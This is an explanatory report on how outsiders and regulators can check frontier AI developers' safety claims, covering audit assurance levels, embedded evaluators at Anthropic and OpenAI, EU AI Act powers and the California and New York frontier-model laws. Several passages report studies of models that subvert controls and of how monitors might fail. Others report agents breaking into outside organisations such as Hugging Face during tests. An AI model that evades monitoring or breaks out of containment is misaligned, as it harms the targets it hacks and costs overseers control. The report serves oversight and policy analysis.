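An audit conclusion should also have an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring live behaviour automatically. A certificate would lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer held. Current practice is slower. On 19 May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which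 covers a period that ended on 16 March. METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 5.5.

### How much the auditor still takes on trust

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe a company is, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that the company's safeguards are poor. The table summarises Brundage and colleagues' definitions of the levels and their very uncertain cost estimates.

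| Level | What the auditor examines | What it still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks or months: black-box tests of several versions, with filters on and off, and a limited set of internal documents | The company's statements about training and practice, and that it is hiding nothing | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, for months: grey-box access, reruns of internal tests, samples of logs, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
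| AAL-3, high | All company activities, over several years: white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to look into anything | That the monitoring works, the hardware is genuine and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same activities, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

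At the two lower levels, an auditor can catch mistakes but will probably miss fraud. An AAL-1 auditor may notice that a company's documents contradict its stated policy, but not that staff ignore the documents. Some professions wouldn't call this an audit. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, because at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Those evaluators mainly did one-off assessments of models and seldom examined how the company was run. Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review among the first to reach AAL-1.

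The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 required better ways of protecting intellectual property and more standardised methods. In January, the paper predicted that these would arrive by early to mid-2026.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are harder because the auditor has to know nothing is missing. Somebody can switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor who reads every document the company provides may never find out. To rule this out, auditors would need to account for the company's computing power with records the company could not falsify, and to monitor its systems continuously. Both require tools that do not yet exist in usable form. The auditors' access must also not become a new way to steal the model. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might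 be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment started soon. They have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

### Who pays and who chooses

The company under audit often pays the auditor, usually chooses it, and controls what it sees. The first two problems are old ones in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and add that conflicts of interest persisted after the United States tightened its rules in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. They also cite the two Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where regulators had deferred too much to the manufacturer's own certification. These cases show how depending on the company being checked can corrupt a check,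 but not how often this happens.

A fee that doesn't depend on the findings removes only part of the auditor's incentive to favor the developer, since the auditor may still hope for the next contract. Other professions treat revenue from one client as a threat to independence when it exceeds about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A specialist firm might be unable to meet this limit because there are so few frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher one may be necessary. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. But many of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one or own shares in one. As a compromise, the paper proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and letting recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work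 under someone else's direction.

Another option is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, which the paper would require at AAL-3 and above. It does not choose a payment model for lower levels, but calls for progress on one by the end of 2026. Some evidence from finance supports two smaller remedies. Audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings, and disclosing the terms of an audit may also help.

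Auditors also need oversight, and the paper's template for it is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. A counterpart for AI would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. Several governments could appoint its board, so that none controlled it alone. Illinois's audit duty and California's rules for auditors are early legal steps in this area.

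METR avoids the payment problem because, according to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no compensation for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. In August METR reported funding commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it can financially afford to annoy a developer. But it still needs access to do the work, and a developer can withhold access just as easily from a critic it doesn't pay.

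Auditing itself also faces objections. Cost is probably the weakest for the largest developers, since even the upper estimates come to a few million dollars a year. The shortage of experts is more serious, and so is uneven participation, which puts companies that submit to audits at a disadvantage against those that don't. A small auditing firm might also decline to examine the most dangerous systems for fear that a developer would sue over an honest but damaging finding. Brundage and colleagues support limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided that either the developer or the auditor remains liable for harm.

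The objection about secrecy is also partly valid, because every auditor that holds sensitive material is another target for thieves. On 31 August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having auditors work on the company's premises reduces the risk of a leak but may let the company watch their tests. The paper calls for secure environments that prevent both.

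Box-ticking may be the hardest problem to fix, because the obvious solutions create other problems. Companies will learn to satisfy rigid criteria without becoming safer, and those criteria will lag behind models that change within months. Loose criteria let a company shop around for an auditor who will give the answer it wants. Financial auditors also face what Brundage and colleagues call an expectations gap, in which the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less.

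### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing external evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. By the end of November the two companies had offered quite different terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
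|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; limits on using what employees say |
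| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a further test of its monitors planned | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

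METR's arrangement with Anthropic has the strongest terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Bank inspectors differ in that the bank doesn't choose them and they have a regulator's powers behind them, though the daily work may be similar. METR's access also falls short of AAL-3, which would give it access to every part of the company.

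SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is the outside reviewer whose work is most relevant to a claim like CB-2, but it has some of the weakest terms. It belongs to the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review, and readers might not learn of an unfavourable finding without that permission. Anthropic has told Reuters that it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

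Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is an example of the payment problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

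OpenAI signed with its four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Transluce, a nonprofit, sets out its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff may read raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety-case documents. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, covers the computing costs and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, controls the text of its report subject to redactions, and will publish which requests OpenAI declined.

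The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction because Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and outsiders have no other way to examine it. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides management will see them, but the public won't.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The team needs that right because it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against publishing a mistaken remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo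 may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangements do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He seems right about the pledge, based on the published terms. The assessments may still uncover things that a test through a public interface would miss.

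In September OpenAI also proposed to require a safety case before a frontier training run may continue. This would move the check to a point before release, when the company may already be using the model internally. OpenAI describes the outside assessments as complementing its safety cases, and Apollo's assignment shows how an outsider could test one. As quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim is false, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence that models have not attempted subversion. Apollo can report such a weakness, but that doesn't stop a training run. Transluce, which may read the safety-case documents, can take a disagreement over access or redactions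 to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but its published terms give it no power to halt a run.

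## Checking a model under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information about a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and access to the model itself, and to fine a company that refuses. It doesn't need the company's agreement, unlike the outside assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI, who see what those companies agreed to show them. The Commission's AI Office exercises these powers, while national authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems.

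Under the EU AI Act, a company can put a model on the market without prior approval from EU regulators. The company, which the Act calls the provider, assesses the model itself and sends its conclusions to the AI Office. How thoroughly those conclusions are checked depends on the Office.

### From the training run to the legal duties

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 defines these as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission's guidelines for providers estimate this number for a typical language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02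 × 10^25, just over the threshold. US state laws set their compute thresholds ten times higher, so any model they classify as frontier also meets the EU presumption. A current flagship model such as Claude Opus 5.5 almost certainly meets the EU presumption.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

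The chairs who drafted the EU's detailed safety rules for these models had assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they doubted that 10^25 would stay a suitable threshold for long. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, hosts their statement.

Once a model qualifies, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article doesn't specify how many test runs are enough or how much help with a weapon is too much, so Anthropic still sets the CB-2 threshold for Opus 5.5.

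### What a signatory files

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, fills in much of this detail. According to the Commission, its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for the few with systemic-risk models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments with deadlines.

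| When | What the signatory does |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Adopts a safety framework; the AI Office gets a copy within five business days |
| By the day of release | Gives the AI Office a Model Report, or an interim version if the full one will be up to 15 business days late |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Updates the Model Report |
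| At least every 12 months | Reviews whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it |
| For at least ten years | Keeps records of its safety work |

The framework must define risk tiers, the protections each tier requires, and how the signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable. METR (2025) has released a public-domain template with headings for these elements. The signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria.

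On 1 December 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, presented this last rule as part of the Act itself. According to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), she said that providers may not continue developing, marketing or using a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks but is less explicit than the Code's rule, so a company that did not sign the Code could dispute her reading. A signatory can't easily dispute it, but still chooses the criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

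In the Model Report for Opus 5.5, Anthropic has to explain why it considers the remaining weapons risk acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It also has to describe its evaluations and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official can use five samples to judge whether a test resembled the threat it stood for. They are of little use for estimating a failure rate, because five samples without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

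Officials bound by confidentiality can also read evidence that is too dangerous to publish, though outsiders then can't judge how well they assess it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when needed to reduce risks, and may not have to publish them for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model.

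### When a provider can do without an external evaluator

Signatories normally have to let independent outsiders test a model for systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. These evaluators' access should include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules. Appendix 3.5 of the chapter allows a signatory to skip the outside evaluation in two situations.

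One is that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the reference as a model that has already been shown to comply with the Code. The comparison has three parts:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
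3. The provider knows of no difference in the models' design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

The other exception applies when the provider looked for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The provider must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A provider that uses either exception has to justify it in the Model Report.

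Both exceptions apply to each risk separately, so METR's testing of Opus 5.5 for AI research abilities would not satisfy the requirement for biological weapons. The red teamers behind the CB-2 finding may or may not meet the Code's independence criteria. Anthropic also compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, as a provider would to claim the first exception. Anthropic may have satisfied the Code through the red teamers' work or through the exception, but only someone with the Model Report can tell which.

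The exception for a failed search is probably the easier one to abuse. Few organisations can test for these risks, and the provider sets the terms that might attract or deter them. The AI Office could check the dates of the search and the offers the provider made if it asks for them.

Providers resisted this part of the Code while it was in draft. A position paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register argues that giving external evaluators compute budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing practice. It also argues that a fixed six-month reporting cycle would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents. The first objection was accurate about practice at the time, but the drafters wanted to change that practice. The second has some merit for a model that has barely changed, as long as the tools and filters around it haven't changed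 either.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, had more than two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Act applies to providers whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice, and the Code has become the practical benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Under Article 55, a provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps.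 It also warns that they may receive more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

The Act requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it, and a recital mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that thorough internal tests are enough, and the Commission would have to show why they are not.

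### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue before it sends a request. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. A provider that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. A request therefore has some value even if nobody can check the reply at once, because a company that exaggerates its safeguards to the Commission takes a legal risk that it might not face for doing the same in a blog post.

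The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the reply is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk without first finding a gap in the documents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. A formal decision specifies the technical means of access and the time limit. Access may extend to the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and the model's internal state while it runs, and may include everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider may not add technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that it can't watch how officials test the model.

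This is the kind of white-box access that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3 and above, and a company can't negotiate it away. But an evaluation under Article 92 gives the Commission access to a model, and doesn't automatically include staff interviews or years of monitoring, so it is better at testing a capability claim than at finding out whether managers followed their own procedures.

Independent experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI providers, including those not under investigation, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but it could count against several of the organisations that know frontier models best, including those that signed with OpenAI in November. The Commission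 can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require mitigation once an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, so a mitigation order ordinarily depends on how well the Commission can test the model. The Commission may also accept a commitment from the provider and make it binding. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

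Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act, supplies incorrect or misleading information, refuses access to its model or fails to comply with a measure the Commission has requested. Before any fine, the provider receives the Commission's preliminary findings, can see its file and has at least 21 days to reply in writing.

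The scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June, can start the process from outside the AI Office. Article 90 allows it to send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and must include reasons and relevant facts. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or designate it as a systemic-risk model. The panel can't compel a provider to do anything, but a third of its members can authorise it to ask the Commission to seek information on its behalf.

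Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for people who work with a provider, and a complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who knows that a Model Report omits bad results can use the inbox to alert the AI Office. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a member of the public who finds a contradiction between two published documents has no equivalent channel.

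### What the Commission has done since August

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission an early reason to use these powers. In tests over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told Commission officials about the incidents before making them public.

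The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the regulator. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It describes one set of requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The requests were headed "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to supply the information the Commission requests.

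On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Virkkunen then confirmed to the news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those that had received requests (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

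*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays reports, which its outlet had not verified, that the two US companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. If so, a formal request succeeded where voluntary cooperation had not. In November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The last question is directly relevant to OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning.

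KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December or perhaps January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In its first four months, the Commission publicly used the first of its powers, requesting information, and talked about using the last. It has announced no evaluations, orders or fines, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether the replies were true.

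### Does the Act reach a model still inside the company?

The incidents happened during testing, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as the main legal uncertainty in the case. Some lawyers argue that the exclusion puts a model under test outside the Act.

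Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gave a narrower answer. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Under this reading, the Commission could investigate an escape but could not check beforehand whether the containment was adequate.

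Bloomberg's sources describe a more ambitious theory, in which the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory fits the wording of Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. It would also let the Commission question a company's internal precautions before anything had gone wrong. But it has to overcome the exclusion for research, and it is hard to see how both provisions can fully apply to the same unreleased model. Courts have not ruled on this. The lawyers' argument is weaker for a model that was already on the market when the company tested it, since the exclusion covers only activity before release.

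Models that a company never releases are even harder to check. A recital to the Act exempts models used purely for internal processes, on certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide how a regulation is interpreted but can't create duties by themselves. So a developer could use a powerful model for AI research for months and argue that it has no duties as a provider because it hasn't placed the model on the market. Signatories to the Code have less room for this argument, because the Code covers a model's whole life, including lighter evaluations at set points during development. But they file the Model Report only at release.

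### How much the AI Office can check

The most direct criticism of the system is in an open letter from November, which Uuk summarises. Its signatories include three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify matters such as computing use and evaluation results. The criticism applies from the first step, since the provider calculates whether its own model exceeds 10^25 operations. A false number would be illegal, but the AI Office would need evidence from outside the company, or from an insider, to know it was false.

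Staffing limits how many claims the Office can examine. Pisonero Hernández reported, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is about three to eight people for each of the 5 to 15 providers the Code's chairs had in mind, and those people also write guidance and follow the science. METR has six people at Anthropic alone. The Office could still examine one or two claims thoroughly, but it probably could not rerun the main evaluations for every flagship model in a year, because leading companies replace theirs every few months.

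The Commission can draw on the scientific panel and hire appointed experts, and in July it named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser on matters including model testing (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until these environments work, the Commission's right to a model's weights is less useful than the regulation suggests, because it needs somewhere safe to run them and people who can draw out the model's best performance. Testing through the provider's own interface would be simpler, but would leave the Commission more dependent on the company it was checking.

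Politics may also affect how strictly the Commission enforces the Act. Bloomberg notes that President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies, and both likely targets of enforcement are American. Virkkunen says the Commission will fully use its powers.

### How high-risk systems get their approval

The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education, credit and policing, to carry out a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. The assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data, record-keeping and human oversight. EU product safety law has used this kind of check for decades.

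In most of these areas the provider does the assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to review any of this beforehand, although a national authority can ask for the documentation later.

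Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The provider can avoid this by fully applying harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a system meets such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the approval procedure for those products.

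A company selling a recruitment tool built on Opus 5.5 would thus do the assessment itself, testing whether the tool ranks applicants accurately and whether a person can overrule it. The company would rely on Anthropic for information about the underlying model and would have no reason to examine the CB-2 finding. The tool's CE mark is therefore no evidence about the model's systemic risks, and even a good Model Report would not show that the tool treats applicants fairly.

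None of this is in force yet. Bertuzzi reported in September 2025 that Virkkunen opposed delaying the Act and insisted that the standards had to be ready (*EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The standards were late, and the EU then postponed the rules through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

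Without a standard, each company has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate, and an authority that disagrees has no agreed measure to cite. Providers of general-purpose models face the same difficulty with "state of the art" evaluation. They can use the Code as a substitute until a harmonised standard exists, but following it doesn't give them the legal presumption of conformity that a standard would.

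## Checking published safety frameworks in California and New York

California and New York rely mainly on developers publishing safety information. Both states' laws require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report publicly on how it assessed each new model. Neither law provides for state officials to test models or gives them a right to a model's weights comparable to the European Commission's. But a developer that breaks its framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk can face a civil penalty.

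California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no compliance record yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the entire original text, so some law-firm summaries are wrong. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, for example, lists an audit duty that the amended Act doesn't contain and gives July 2027 as the effective date.

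### From the framework to the penalty

Both laws concern catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control. Anthropic's CB-2 claim about Claude Opus 5.5 concerns the first of these.

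In California the procedure for a large frontier developer has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a frontier AI framework describing its approach to ten subjects. They include its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using models internally.
2. It follows the framework and reviews it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
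3. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it publishes a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough.
4. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
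5. If it fails to do any of this, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about these risks or its compliance, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

Outsiders can compare what the company promised in its framework with what it claims to have done in its transparency report, and a mismatch is evidence of a breach. For Opus 5.5, they would compare Anthropic's own threshold with the system card. The law requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in the assessment, but it doesn't require the developer to use any, name them or publish their findings. The transparency report also covers only assessments that the framework calls for, so a developer with an undemanding framework has less to summarise.

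Under SB 53, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic report on a new model's uses and restrictions and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. But the Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The calculation of training compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which outsiders can rarely measure. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

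### Where New York differs

The amended RAISE Act copies most of SB 53, but several differences affect how much the state can check. The table compares the New York State Senate's text of the amendment with California's law.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All frontier models | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject |
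| Who receives summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Alternative to the three-month schedule | A reasonable schedule that the developer sets | A reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Power to add requirements | Agencies can recommend new definitions | The office can make rules, including new reporting duties |
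| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The words "in detail" could help a New York attorney general argue that a vague framework doesn't comply, whereas a Californian developer could more easily reply that it had described its approach. The new office could also use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is enough. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad.

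New York also forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The information that the Act lists for this statement is about owners, addresses and contacts rather than safety, so the requirement resembles a licence but does not check safety. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, and it will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so readers will at least know which developers accept that the law covers them.

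The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's territorial limit could help its law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state laws burdening trade between states. The deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and only California's law protects whistleblowers.

Both states considered stronger checks but dropped them, so both depend on someone noticing that a published document is wrong. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's legislature originally passed a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments removed the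 ban. California legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

### What an attorney general would have to prove

The difficulty of proving a breach depends on its type.

| Alleged breach | What the attorney general would have to show | Where the evidence would be |
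|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete document | The law covered the developer, which did not publish or send what it had to | The company's website and the state's own files |
| Broken framework | The framework required a step that the developer did not take | Dated versions of the framework, system cards, test logs, records of release decisions, staff |
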